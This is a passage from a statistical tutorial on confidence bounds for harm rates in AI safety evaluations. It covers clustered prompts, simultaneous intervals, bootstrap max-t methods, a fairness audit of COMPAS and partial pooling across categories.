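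Prompts in safety evaluations are often clustered. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that benchmark makers generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. Even a weak correlation within families inflates the variance considerably when the families are large. With $\rho=0.1$, the design effect is 1.9 for families of ten and 3.4 for families of 25. Software tests are also clustered when many tasks come from one code repository. A grader's errors can be correlated too, for example when an evaluator checks it on several texts by the same author, because the grader may read that author's style well or badly in all of them.

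### Repeated responses to one prompt

An evaluator who collects five responses to each of 100 prompts has 500 results but only 100 prompts. The responses come from separate runs of the model, so their random variation is independent, but responses to the same prompt share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard. Miller warns against calculating a pooled standard error from all the responses as if they were independent. At a harm rate of 14%, the pooled formula gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the five responses to each prompt were always all harmful or all harmless, the extra responses would add no information, and the true standard error would be 3.5 points even if the 100 prompts were independent.

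The remedy is to average the responses within each prompt, then calculate a standard error from the 100 averages. If every prompt has the same number of responses, this is the same as using the clustered formula with prompts as clusters. In the running example, the prompts are themselves clustered by scenario, so the averages go into Miller's formula with scenarios as the clusters. Repeated responses need no separate adjustment, because the variation between scenario totals already includes the variation between prompts and between responses.

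Splitting the variance into three parts shows what each kind of extra data can achieve. With $K$ responses to every prompt,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scenario}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{phrasing}}}{Sm}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{SmK}.$$

Adding responses reduces only the last term, and adding phrasings reduces only the last two. In the category with a 14% rate and $\rho=0.3$, the first term alone keeps the standard error at or above 4.2 points, however many phrasings and responses the evaluator adds.

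Averaging within prompts also makes clear what is being estimated. Kaur discusses a model card in which Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. As a count of prompts, this gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and published no count of harmful responses, so readers cannot recover the rate per response, which matters more to users. The rate of prompts with at least one harmful response also tends to rise as the evaluator samples more responses per prompt, whereas the average within prompts estimates the same quantity for any $K$.

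### Why Bonferroni does not help

The Bonferroni correction widens intervals because there are ten of them. It uses each standard error unchanged, so it cannot compensate for one that is too small.

Under the normal approximation, a Bonferroni interval for ten categories extends 2.81 standard errors on each side of the score. If the evaluator uses the ordinary standard error when the design effect is 2.2, the interval really extends only $2.81/1.48$, or 1.89, true standard errors. Its coverage is then 94.2% instead of 99.5%. With independent errors in the ten categories, the chance that all the intervals hold is

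$$0.942^{10}\approx 0.55,$$

instead of the intended 95%. Without the Bonferroni correction, each nominal 95% interval would have 81% coverage, and all ten would hold in only 13% of evaluations.

Adding scenarios of the same kind would not raise the 55%, because the ordinary and true standard errors shrink by the same factor. The evaluator could reach 95% by raising the multiplier to 4.16, but that is the Bonferroni multiplier for about 1,600 categories. It is simpler to correct the standard error and then apply the usual multiplier.

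For a harm rate, one way to do this is to put $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ in place of $n$ in the Wilson interval. Anglin describes a further reduction, which survey statisticians use because an estimate of clustered variance from 20 scenarios is itself uncertain. It multiplies $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ by $(\kappa/t)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the normal multiplier and $t$ is the corresponding value from Student's $t$ distribution, here with 19 degrees of freedom. The limits for the category with 14 harmful responses then become:

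| Wilson interval for 14 of 100 | Alone | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | 8.5–22.1% | 6.9–26.4% |
| $\rho=0.3$ | 6.7–26.9% | 5.0–33.7% |
| $\rho=0.3$, with the $t$ reduction | 6.4–27.9% | 4.4–36.7% |

With independent prompts, the simultaneous intervals were just narrow enough to show that this category has a higher harm rate than the two clean categories. With $\rho=0.3$, the wider intervals overlap and no longer establish the difference, because this category's lower limit is about 5% and the clean categories' upper limits, calculated below, are above 8%.

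### Categories with no harmful responses

In a clean category every result equals the average, so every deviation in Miller's formula is zero, and so is the clustered standard error. We also can't estimate $\rho$ from the data, because the estimate is a ratio of two variances that are both zero. Standard survey methods do not solve this problem. According to the documentation for *svyciprop*, a function for proportions in the statistical language R, none of its methods works when the observed proportion is exactly 0 or 1. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) excludes simulated samples with an estimated variance of zero, so its coverage results do not apply to clean categories.

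Clustering still matters when a category shows no harmful responses, because it makes that result more likely at any given harm rate. If the true rate were 3%, 100 independent prompts would all draw harmless responses in 4.8% of evaluations. If the five phrasings of each of the 20 scenarios always gave the same result, this would happen in $0.97^{20}$, or 54%, of evaluations.

These two extremes bracket the upper bound without any estimate of $\rho$. For ten simultaneous bounds, each with an error allowance of 0.5%, they are

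$$1-0.005^{1/100}=5.2\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.005^{1/20}=23.3\%.$$

The first bound treats the prompts as 100 independent observations, and the second treats them as 20. The second bound holds for any dependence between phrasings if the scenarios are independent. The chance that a scenario is clean in all five phrasings is at most the chance that it is clean in any given one, $1-p$, so the chance that all 20 scenarios are clean is at most $(1-p)^{20}$. An evaluator who knows nothing about $\rho$ can therefore claim only that the harm rate in a clean category is below 23.3%.

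#### The beta-binomial model

A narrower bound requires a model of how scenarios differ. The beta-binomial model gives each scenario its own harm rate $p_s$, which follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Given $p_s$, the results of the scenario's prompts are independent. Setting the two parameters of the beta distribution to

$$\frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

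makes the average rate $p$ and the correlation within scenarios exactly $\rho$. The chance that a scenario produces no harmful responses in $m$ phrasings is then

$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{p\,(1-\rho)}{1-\rho+j\rho}\right).$$

Each factor is the chance that the next phrasing gets a harmless response when the previous $j$ did. The factors rise toward 1 because each harmless response makes it more likely that the model handles the scenario well. With $\rho=0.3$, the risk of a harmful response to the fifth phrasing after four harmless responses is 37% of the risk on the first. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this product, raised to the power $S$, equals the error allowance.

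The table compares this bound with the common shortcut of putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula. All the bounds are for a clean category among ten.

| $\rho$ | Effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound | Clopper–Pearson bound with $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.1 | 71 | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 11.2% | 14.7% |
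| 1 | 20 | 23.3% | 23.3% |

#### Why the effective sample size is only approximate

The shortcut comes from survey statistics. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Graubard and Korn, 1998) proposes modifying the exact binomial interval for surveys with few positive cases, and applies the method to HIV prevalence and cocaine use. In Franco and colleagues' version, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ replaces the number of trials and $\hat p\,n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ replaces the count, without rounding. The category with 14 harmful responses would be treated as 6.4 events in 45.5 trials.

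The Clopper–Pearson interval loses its coverage guarantee when the effective sample size $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ replaces the number of prompts, because the resulting count does not follow a binomial distribution. The effective sample size matches the variance of the score, but an exact interval depends on the whole distribution of the count. Noonan likewise warns that the equivalence is only approximate and applies to the variance, so it does not guarantee coverage. Instead of putting $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ into Clopper–Pearson, Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the original counts together with one from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial.

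The shortcut is too cautious in every intermediate row of the table, but it isn't always too cautious. In simulations by Franco and colleagues, all the intervals they tried, including Clopper–Pearson, contained the true value too rarely when they used a simple estimate of the effective sample size from clustered data. They attribute this mainly to the uncertainty of that estimate.

The beta-binomial bound also depends on the assumed distribution of risk across scenarios, because $\rho$ alone does not determine the chance of a clean sample. If about 2% of scenarios always drew a harmful response and the rest had a risk of 4.7%, $\rho$ would be 0.3 and the bound would be 6.8%. If about three quarters of scenarios had no risk and the rest had a risk of 37%, $\rho$ would also be 0.3, but the bound would be 9.5%. A clean sample cannot distinguish these cases from the beta distribution, which gives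 a bound of 8.4%.

#### Choosing a correlation for a clean category

$\rho$ has to come from somewhere else, and the other categories of the same evaluation are an obvious source. Franco and colleagues similarly estimate one $\rho$ for all the strata, or subgroups, of a survey. They admit that assuming a single $\rho$ is too simple to be realistic, but in their simulations the improvement in coverage from the more stable estimate more than offset the possible bias.

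A shared $\rho$ is riskier when harm rates differ widely, because the correlation between yes-or-no results depends on how common a "yes" is. Noonan considers normally distributed underlying scores with a correlation of 0.6 within clusters. Counting the top 10% of scores as events gives a correlation between events of 0.32, but counting only the top 1% gives 0.18. If harmful responses arose in this way, a $\rho$ estimated from a category with many harmful responses would be too high for a category with few, and the bound would be conservative. Other forms of dependence don't show this decline, so a cautious evaluator would report bounds for several values of $\rho$.

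The assumption about correlation strongly affects how many prompts an evaluation needs. For ten simultaneous bounds of 1%, each category needs 528 independent prompts, all with harmless responses. With five phrasings per scenario and a beta-binomial $\rho$ of 0.3, it needs 174 scenarios, or 870 prompts. If the evaluator assumes nothing about $\rho$, it needs 528 scenarios, and extra phrasings do not reduce that number.

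### When the scenarios are the whole target

Clustering can be ignored if the evaluation includes every scenario that the claim is about. For example, a company might have a list of 20 requests that its model must refuse and want to know the harm rate on only those. Anglin frames the choice as whether the collections of text are a sample of the texts that the classifier will be used on, or all of them.

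Survey theory also covers the cases in between. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, uses a variance formula with a correction for drawing without replacement from a limited pool. If the target consists of $S_0$ scenarios with $m_0$ possible phrasings each, the three-part variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\Big(1-\frac{S}{S_0}\Big)\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scenario}}}{S}+\Big(1-\frac{m}{m_0}\Big)\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{phrasing}}}{Sm}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{SmK}.$$

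The first term disappears when the evaluation includes all the scenarios, and the second disappears when it also includes all the phrasings. In the category with 14 harmful responses, including every scenario but only a small random sample of phrasings would reduce the standard error to 2.9 points if $\rho$ is 0.3. The ordinary formula for independent prompts gives 3.5 points, which would be somewhat too large. For a clean category, the bound of 5.2% holds for the fixed prompts whatever $\rho$ is, because only the separately generated responses are random.

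The same reasoning determines which groups count as clusters. Strong correlation within a group requires a wider interval only if another evaluation could have drawn different groups. Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500, a mathematics test, by subject and difficulty. When each simulated evaluation used problems from a random selection of these groups, intervals calculated as if the problems were independent covered the target only 58% of the time. When every evaluation kept the same mix of groups, coverage was 99%.

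An evaluator who leaves the choice of scenarios out of the standard error has to limit the claim to the scenarios tested. A harm rate of 14% on 20 scenarios is weak evidence about a twenty-first. If the report calls the score a model's harm rate for violent crime or privacy, readers will apply it to requests outside the evaluation, so the wider clustered interval is appropriate.

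## Correlated scores across categories

The probability that all ten intervals contain their true scores depends on how the errors are correlated, so it cannbe determined from the ten standard errors alone, even if they are all correct. If the scores tend to be too high or too low together, the misses are concentrated in fewer evaluations, and the Bonferroni multiplier of 2.81 is larger than necessary.

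### The covariance of two scores

The covariance of the scores for categories $k$ and $l$ is the sum of $\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,y_j)$ over all pairs with one prompt from each category, divided by $n_kn_l$, where $n_k$ is the number of prompts in category $k$. Dividing this covariance by the product of the two standard errors gives the correlation between the scores' errors. If every prompt has one label and is independent of all the others, every term in the sum is zero.

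Prompts with two labels are the simplest exception. A request for a former partner's home address, for example, might count under both privacy and violent crime. It then appears in both categories, and the pair it forms with itself contributes its whole variance, $\sigma^2$. Suppose $n_{kl}$ prompts have both labels, the same outcome counts in both categories, and all prompts have the same variance. Then

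$$\mathrm{Corr}(\hat p_k,\hat p_l)=\frac{n_{kl}\,\sigma^2/(n_kn_l)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2/n_k}\,\sqrt{\sigma^2/n_l}}=\frac{n_{kl}}{\sqrt{n_kn_l}}.$$

Two categories of 100 prompts that share 30 therefore have errors correlated at $30/100$, or 0.3. If the grader gives a separate verdict for each label, the correlation falls to 0.3 times the correlation between the two verdicts, because a response can reveal an address without encouraging violence. Overlap also makes the two categories easier to compare, because the shared prompts cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The standard error of the difference is 16% smaller than for two separate samples.

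Phrasing templates link categories that have no prompts in common. In the running example, 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs between any two categories share a template. Let $\tau$ be the correlation between results on two different scenarios in the same template, and suppose it is the same within and between categories. The covariance is then $2{,}000\,\tau\sigma^2/100^2$. Shared templates also increase each category's own variance, and with $\rho$ for the correlation within scenarios the result is

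$$\mathrm{Corr}(\hat p_k,\hat p_l)=\frac{20\tau}{1+4\rho+19\tau}.$$

With $\rho=0.3$, a $\tau$ of only 0.05 correlates every two categories at 0.32. This correlation matters only for a claim about new templates.

Using one grader for all prompts can correlate the errors on every pair of prompts if the scores are meant to reflect an expert panel's verdicts rather than the grader's own rule. A lenient grader then shifts all ten scores in the same direction. If this shift has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across the graders that the evaluator might have used, two categories with 100 independent prompts each and harm rates of 14% have errors correlated at 0.25. With 1,000 prompts each, the correlation is 0.77, because the extra prompts reduce only the error that the categories do not share.

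Evaluators also create correlation when they report each category's difference from the overall mean. If ten independent categories have the same size and variance, subtracting their common mean gives any two differences a correlation of $-1/9$, because an unusually high score in one category raises the mean and lowers the other categories' differences from it. Subtracting the score of one reference category instead gives any two differences a correlation of 0.5, because both include the error in the reference score.

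### Max-t bounds

The intervals $\hat p_k\pm c\,\mathrm{SE}_k$ all contain their targets exactly when the largest standardized error,

$$M=\max_k\frac{|\hat p_k-p_k|}{\mathrm{SE}_k},$$

is no greater than $c$. The ideal multiplier is therefore the 95th percentile of $M$. Max-t bounds estimate it with a bootstrap, which imitates repeated evaluations by drawing new samples from the results already collected. For independent prompts, the procedure is:

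1. Draw 1,000 prompts with replacement from the evaluation's 1,000, keeping each prompt's result and labels attached.
2. Recompute all the category scores from this one resample.
3. Subtract the original score from each new one, drop the sign, and divide by the category's standard error.
4. Keep only the largest of these values.
5. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 95th percentile of the kept values as the multiplier $c$.

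The second step preserves the correlation. If a prompt with two labels appears three times in a resample, it counts three times in both of its categories. Ten separate bootstraps would lose the correlation.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012), in *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums*, proved that a variant of this method works in large samples. Their multiplier bootstrap leaves the prompts in place and gives each one a random weight $\xi_i$ from the standard normal distribution. The simulated error for category $k$ is

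$$e_k^*=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}\xi_i\,(y_i-\hat p_k),$$

and a prompt with two labels has the same weight in both categories. The theory allows any correlation between the scores. The number of scores enters the error bound only through its logarithm, so there can be more scores than prompts. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Data Bootstrap*, review later improvements and give the max-t interval in the form used here. They also describe a step-down test that works like Holm's but recalculates the multiplier by resampling after each round of rejections.

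The procedure keeps the largest error, not the largest score. Intervals made by bootstrapping the highest harm rate directly can be unreliable. *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) tested this approach for the largest of several proportions and found that its coverage was too low in small and moderate samples. The problem can persist in large samples when two or more true rates are tied for the highest.

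Resampling also cannot reveal an error that every prompt shares. All the resamples come from responses labeled by the same grader, so they contain no information about how a different grader would have changed the scores.

### What the correlation is worth

The multiplier for ten categories lies between 1.96 and 2.80 if the errors are normally distributed and the standard errors are accurate. It cannot be lower than 1.96 because the largest of ten errors is at least as large as any one of them. The upper limit follows from Šidák's inequality, which implies that two-sided normal intervals need the largest multiplier when the errors are independent. The table shows how the multiplier falls as the correlation rises, assuming that every pair of categories has the same correlation.

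| Correlation between categories | Multiplier for ten categories | Width compared with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | less than 1% narrower |
| 0.3 | 2.77 | 1% narrower |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 3% narrower |
| 0.7 | 2.61 | 7% narrower |
| 0.9 | 2.38 | 15% narrower |
| 1 | 1.96 | 30% narrower |

Moderate correlation therefore does little to narrow the intervals. At a correlation of 0.5, max-t bounds narrow them about as much as 6% more prompts would. Bonferroni intervals remain valid at every correlation if each standard error is right, and errors in the standard errors matter far more than the choice of multiplier. In the template example above, a $\tau$ of 0.05 reduces the multiplier by about 1% but makes each standard error 20% larger. An evaluator who used the correlation to narrow the intervals but overlooked its effect on the standard errors would make the bounds worse.

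Simultaneous bounds, whether from max-t or Bonferroni, also show which categories could be the worst. The evaluator finds the highest lower limit and keeps every category whose upper limit reaches it. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe this rule in their review as a way to choose the best policy, and it works equally well for finding the highest harm rate. In at least 95% of evaluations, the categories kept include the true worst one. In the running example, with independent prompts and exact Bonferroni intervals, the rule excludes only the two categories with no harmful responses. The other eight could still be the worst, including the two with one harmful response each. With a scenario correlation of 0.3, the evaluator cannot rule out any of the ten.

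### Resampling whole clusters

The theory behind max-t bounds requires independent units, but prompts that share a scenario are not independent. If the evaluator resamples the running example's prompts one at a time, the bootstrap breaks up the scenarios and reproduces the ordinary standard errors, so max-t bounds fail for the same reason as Bonferroni's.

The remedy is to resample whole scenarios. Each time a scenario is drawn, all five of its prompts come with it, in every category where they count. In the multiplier version, all the prompts of scenario $s$ share one random weight:

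$$e_k^*=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_s\xi_s\sum_{i\in s\cap k}(y_i-\hat p_k).$$

The evaluator then divides by the clustered standard error. If a scenario has prompts in two categories, the shared weight accounts for the resulting correlation in the bounds. In the running example, each scenario belongs to one category, so the errors are independent across categories for a claim about the same five templates. Ten such categories therefore again need a multiplier of 2.80.

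The bounds also need the $t$ adjustment because each category has only 20 scenarios, which raises the Bonferroni multiplier from 2.81 to 3.17. The multiplier bootstrap does not include this increase because it treats the standard error as known. The evaluator can account for part of the increase by drawing scenarios with replacement and recomputing the standard errors in each resample, although the resulting $t$ ratios become unstable when harmful responses are rare.

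### Scenarios crossed with templates

Clustering by scenario alone is not enough for a claim about new templates. Two prompts in the running example may share a scenario or a template, and neither grouping is nested within the other. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) gives the example of students and teachers, where two students' results may be related because they have the same teacher. Two-way clustering allows dependence between any two observations that share at least one cluster.

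The usual variance estimator, which economists call CGM after Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, extends directly to covariances between categories:

$$\hat V_{kl}=\hat V_{kl}^{\text{scenario}}+\hat V_{kl}^{\text{template}}-\hat V_{kl}^{\text{both}}.$$

Each term sums the products $(y_i-\hat p_k)(y_j-\hat p_l)$ over the pairs that share the named cluster and divides by $n_kn_l$. The last term subtracts the pairs counted in both of the first two. In the running example, these are the prompts paired with themselves. For two different categories, only the template term remains.

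*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that a matching resampling method, the pigeonhole bootstrap, is valid in large samples. The bootstrap draws scenarios and templates separately, so a prompt whose scenario is drawn twice and whose template is drawn three times counts six times. *Inference for high-dimensional exchangeable arrays* (2020) gives the corresponding theory for many scores at once, so max-t bounds are possible for crossed clusters too.

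#### Five templates are too few

These methods need many clusters of both kinds, and the running example has 200 scenarios but only five templates. Suppose prompts from the five templates, 200 each, produced 16, 9, 7, 5 and 3 of the 40 harmful responses. The templates' harm rates then range from 8% to 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Because five values give only four degrees of freedom, a 95% interval for the underlying standard deviation runs from 1.5 to 7.2 points, even if template rates follow a normal distribution.

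With scenario clusters alone and $\rho=0.3$, the overall harm rate has a standard error of 0.9 points and a 95% interval of 2.2% to 5.8%. Adding the template term raises the standard error to 1.2 points. With a cautious four degrees of freedom, the interval widens to 0.7% to 7.3%. For ten simultaneous intervals, four degrees of freedom would require a multiplier of 5.6 instead of 2.81.

The pigeonhole bootstrap does not solve the problem, because drawing five templates with replacement can produce only 126 different combinations. According to the 2018 paper on multiway clustering, there was no known theory for a fixed, small number of clusters in this setting. The normal model is also doubtful, because the makers chose the templates by hand rather than sampling them from a defined population. Without that model, five templates support only weak conclusions. Even if all five were safe by some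 agreed standard and were a random sample, the zero-event bound would still allow up to 45% of other templates to be unsafe.

An evaluator can still make firm claims about these five templates. The clustered intervals from the previous section apply to new scenarios written in the same templates, with each template weighted equally. The evaluator can also compare templates. The first template's harm rate is 6.5 points higher than the last one's, which is about 3.5 standard errors if $\rho$ is 0.3. This exceeds the 2.81 needed when comparing all ten pairs at once, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Claims about other wordings would require more templates.

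### Audits of many overlapping groups

Max-t bounds help more when many groups overlap heavily. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) develops a version for audits that compare a model's performance across groups of people. One example uses simulated data and a prediction method whose intervals contain the outcome in 90% of cases overall. The aim is to find how low this rate might fall on any stretch of the input variable, which runs from 0 to 5. With possible endpoints every 0.1, there are 1,275 stretches.

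A one-sided Bonferroni correction for 1,275 bounds has a multiplier of 3.95, but it ignores that neighboring stretches share most of their records. If the records are evenly spread, the scores for the stretches from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 1.1 have a correlation of 0.95. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation. From 4,000 records, Cherian and Candès could say with 95% confidence that every stretch of length 1 had a rate of at least 80.2% and every stretch of length 2 had a rate of at least 83.0%.

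Their method bounds each group's disparity, which is its average result minus a target, either a fixed number or the overall mean. If the target is the overall mean, the method recalculates it in every resample, and the standard-error formula accounts for the group's own contribution to it. For ten equal groups with the same mean, the formula gives 0.9 times the usual variance, which matches a direct calculation.

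#### Rescaling for small groups

Small groups are the main difficulty. Their scores vary so much that they would dominate the largest raw error, and a single margin wide enough for them would be far too wide for the other groups. Estimated standard errors are unreliable in the smallest groups, which makes it risky to correct for this by dividing by them. Cherian and Candès first tried multiplying each group's error by both its true and observed shares of the records. This made the bootstrap valid but the bounds almost useless. A group with a tenth of the records would get a margin 100 times as wide as the whole sample's, compared with about three times under the usual square-root rule.

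Their final lower bound corrects the scale. With $\hat P(G)$ for group $G$'s share of the records and $\hat\epsilon(G)$ for its estimated disparity, it is

$$\hat\epsilon(G)-t^*\,\frac{\hat s(G)}{\hat P(G)^2},\qquad \hat s(G)=\max\{\hat P(G),\,p_*\}^{3/2}\,\hat\sigma.$$

Here $t^*$ is the chosen percentile of the largest bootstrap error after the same rescaling. The margin follows the square-root rule for groups whose share is above the threshold $p_*$, which the authors set at 1%. Below that threshold, the margin grows faster as the share shrinks, so a group with 0.5% of the records gets a margin 2.8 times as wide as the rule would give. The method can mix each group's own standard deviation with the pooled one to obtain $\hat\sigma$, but the authors recommend the pooled value alone by default, because estimating a separate value for each group can reduce coverage in small samples.

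Their simulations aimed for simultaneous coverage of 90%. The table gives the results from 200 trials of each kind.

| Records | Simulated regression, before rescaling | Simulated regression, after rescaling | Prediction intervals, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 84% | 81.5% |
| 200 | 83% | 81% | 87% |
| 400 | 86% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 800 | 89.5% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| 1,600 | 90.5% | 88% | 91% |

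Coverage falls clearly short with a few hundred records and comes close to the target at 1,600. Rescaling makes the bounds much more informative. In the regression with 400 records, the bounds identified 43% of the groups whose error was truly below a set limit, up from 15% before rescaling. The running example has 1,000 prompts but only 200 independent scenarios, so the rows near the top of this table apply to it.

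#### Certifying and flagging

One of the two tasks Cherian and Candès distinguish is certification, which means declaring that a group's performance is acceptable. All the certificates together must be correct with the stated probability. An auditor can issue them from the simultaneous bounds or test every group against one fixed tolerance. The fixed-tolerance test is easier to compute for very large collections of groups, but its error rate is usually below the permitted level, so it misses some groups that deserve a certificate. In small samples, its error rate can exceed the permitted level. In one simulation with a permitted error rate of 10%, between 12.5% and 17% of audits with 100 to 800 records issued a false certificate.

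Flagging identifies groups with unacceptable performance. A false flag is less harmful than a false certificate, so flagging controls only the false discovery rate, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on bootstrap p-values. For a target known in advance, the procedure provably controls this rate in large samples if the groups don't overlap or if the outcomes are yes-or-no, in which case the groups can overlap by any amount. In tests on census data with a permitted rate of 10%, the actual false discovery rate never exceeded 4.5%.

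The choice between certifying and flagging determines who benefits when data are scarce. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) contrasts an "optimist", who presumes a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a "pessimist", who presumes the reverse. Small groups rarely have enough data to overturn either presumption. The paper also criticizes an earlier proposal that multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the data. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data would pass even if the model were wrong about every member, and collecting more data on a group could turn a pass into a failure. The rescaling by Cherian and Candès avoids these problems by widening the bound for a small group without changing the standard.

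#### The COMPAS audit

Their main real example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The data, which the news organization ProPublica obtained in 2016, cover 6,781 people. Cherian and Candès looked for groups, formed from combinations of race, sex and age, whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. A false positive is someone whom the tool rated high-risk but who did not reoffend within two years. The paper gives the number of groups searched as 58 in one place and 48 in another. The audit held the false discovery rate to 10% and flagged younger Black defendants and nearly every group under 25, so the problem affected more than one race.

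Cherian and Candès also examined how often people rated high-risk reoffended, the measure that the tool's makers preferred. Among 2,525 Black and white defendants with high-risk ratings, they found with 90% confidence that this proportion was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants. Because that comparison involves only one group, it needs no simultaneous method. In the journal version (2024), they report that they then computed simultaneous 90% intervals for 58 groups in under a second on a laptop. The intervals supported the makers' claim of equal performance for several Black subgroups, but not all. A separate search flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25, because high-risk ratings were correct less often for them than for the average defendant.

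All these guarantees assume independent records from one population. That assumption is plausible when each record is a different person, but in the running example it would treat five phrasings of one scenario as five independent records. The published algorithms draw records one at a time, so an evaluator would have to change them to draw whole scenarios. The number of scenarios would then determine whether the large-sample theory applies.

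### Why the bootstrap fails for clean categories

If a category has no harmful responses, its resamples have none either, so the bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as the standard-error formulas do. If the category's true rate is 1% and it has 100 independent prompts, there is a 37% chance of observing no harmful responses, so simultaneous coverage would be at most 63%, however accurate the other nine intervals were.

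The theory excludes this case because it requires every score's variance to stay above some positive level. The original multiplier-bootstrap paper notes that this condition cannot be dropped in general. Software may hide the problem by treating zero divided by zero as zero. The clean categories then never supply the largest error, so the procedure effectively ignores them. In the running example with independent prompts, the multiplier would fall from 2.80 to 2.73, the correct value for eight categories.

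*Bootstrapping Max Statistics in High Dimensions* (2018) deals with the same problem for observations spread over many cells, where empty cells have intervals of zero width. It gives bounds only for cells with enough observations. In a simulation with 1,000 cells and a minimum of five observations per cell, simultaneous coverage was 93.7% for 500 observations and 94.4% for 1,000, close to the intended 95%. In the running example, a minimum of five harmful responses would leave only three categories, those with 6, 9 and 14. The seven categories with the lowest harm rates would get no upper bound, although these are the ones for which an evaluator would most want one.

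Categories with very few harmful responses are nearly as troublesome as those with none. For one harmful response in 100, the max-t bootstrap interval has an upper limit of about 3.8%, while the exact simultaneous interval has an upper limit of 7.9%. The bootstrap limit is even lower than the exact limit for a category with no harmful responses, which is 5.8%.

The pooled standard deviation that Cherian and Candès recommend avoids intervals of zero width. With ten categories of equal size, it gives each one the same margin. In the running example, this margin is 7.2 points if the prompts are independent, so a clean category would have an upper limit of 7.2%. But this limit depends mainly on the variation in the three categories with the most harmful responses. Without them, the margin for the other seven would be only 4.2 points, which is smaller than the exact bound of 5.5% for a clean category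 among seven.

For rare harms, an evaluator therefore does better to use the exact bounds, or the beta-binomial bounds if prompts are clustered, with a Bonferroni correction for the ten categories.

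## Hierarchical models of category scores

All the bounds so far estimate a category's harm rate from that category's own prompts. A hierarchical model also uses the results from the other nine categories. It treats the ten true rates as draws from one distribution, estimates that distribution from all the results, and moves each category's estimate toward the distribution's mean. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it falls between giving every category the same rate (complete pooling) and treating the categories as unrelated (no pooling).

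### Partial pooling in the running example

The simplest version is a beta-binomial model like the earlier one for scenarios, but with categories in their place:

$$p_k\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(\nu\varphi,\;\nu(1-\varphi)\big),\qquad x_k\mid p_k\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n_k,p_k).$$

Here $p_k$ is the true harm rate of category $k$, and $x_k$ is its number of harmful responses to $n_k$ prompts. The average rate across categories is $\varphi$, and a larger $\nu$ means that the rates lie closer together. The beta distribution is the prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before the category's own results come in. Bayes' rule combines it with those results to give the posterior, another beta distribution, with mean

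$$\frac{x_k+\nu\varphi}{n_k+\nu}=\frac{n_k}{n_k+\nu}\cdot\frac{x_k}{n_k}+\frac{\nu}{n_k+\nu}\cdot\varphi.$$

The prior therefore counts as much as $\nu$ extra prompts with average results. *DIAG* (2026) uses this formula to score mathematics topics, with $\nu$ fixed in advance. Evaluators can also estimate $\nu$ from the data, which makes the method empirical Bayes. In the running example, the overall rate is 4%, and matching the variance of the ten counts gives $\nu \approx 22$. Rounding this to 25 gives the convenient prior Beta(1, 24) and a posterior mean of $(x_k+1)/125$.

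| | 0 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0% | 14% |
| Posterior mean | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| 95% posterior interval, one category | 0.02–2.9% | 6.9–18.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson interval, one category | 0–3.6% | 7.9–22.4% |
| Upper limits with 95% posterior probability for all ten | 4.2% | 20.5% |
| Exact simultaneous upper bounds | 5.2% | 25.1% |

With 100 prompts, a category's estimate moves a fifth of the way from the observed rate to the mean. With 20 prompts, it would move more than half the way, so an observed rate of 15% (3 harmful responses) would give an estimate of 8.9%.

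The table assumes independent prompts. If results within the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, chance explains more of the spread between categories, and each category's 100 prompts carry as much information as about 45 independent prompts. Both changes pull the estimates more strongly toward the overall mean, and the estimate for the worst category falls to about 10%.

### What pooling gains

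A tutorial for Stan, a program that fits Bayesian models, applies partial pooling to 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. It estimates each player's batting average from his first 45 attempts and gives his record for the rest of the season. For 15 of the 18 players, the pooled estimate was closer to the later average than the raw average from the first 45 attempts was.

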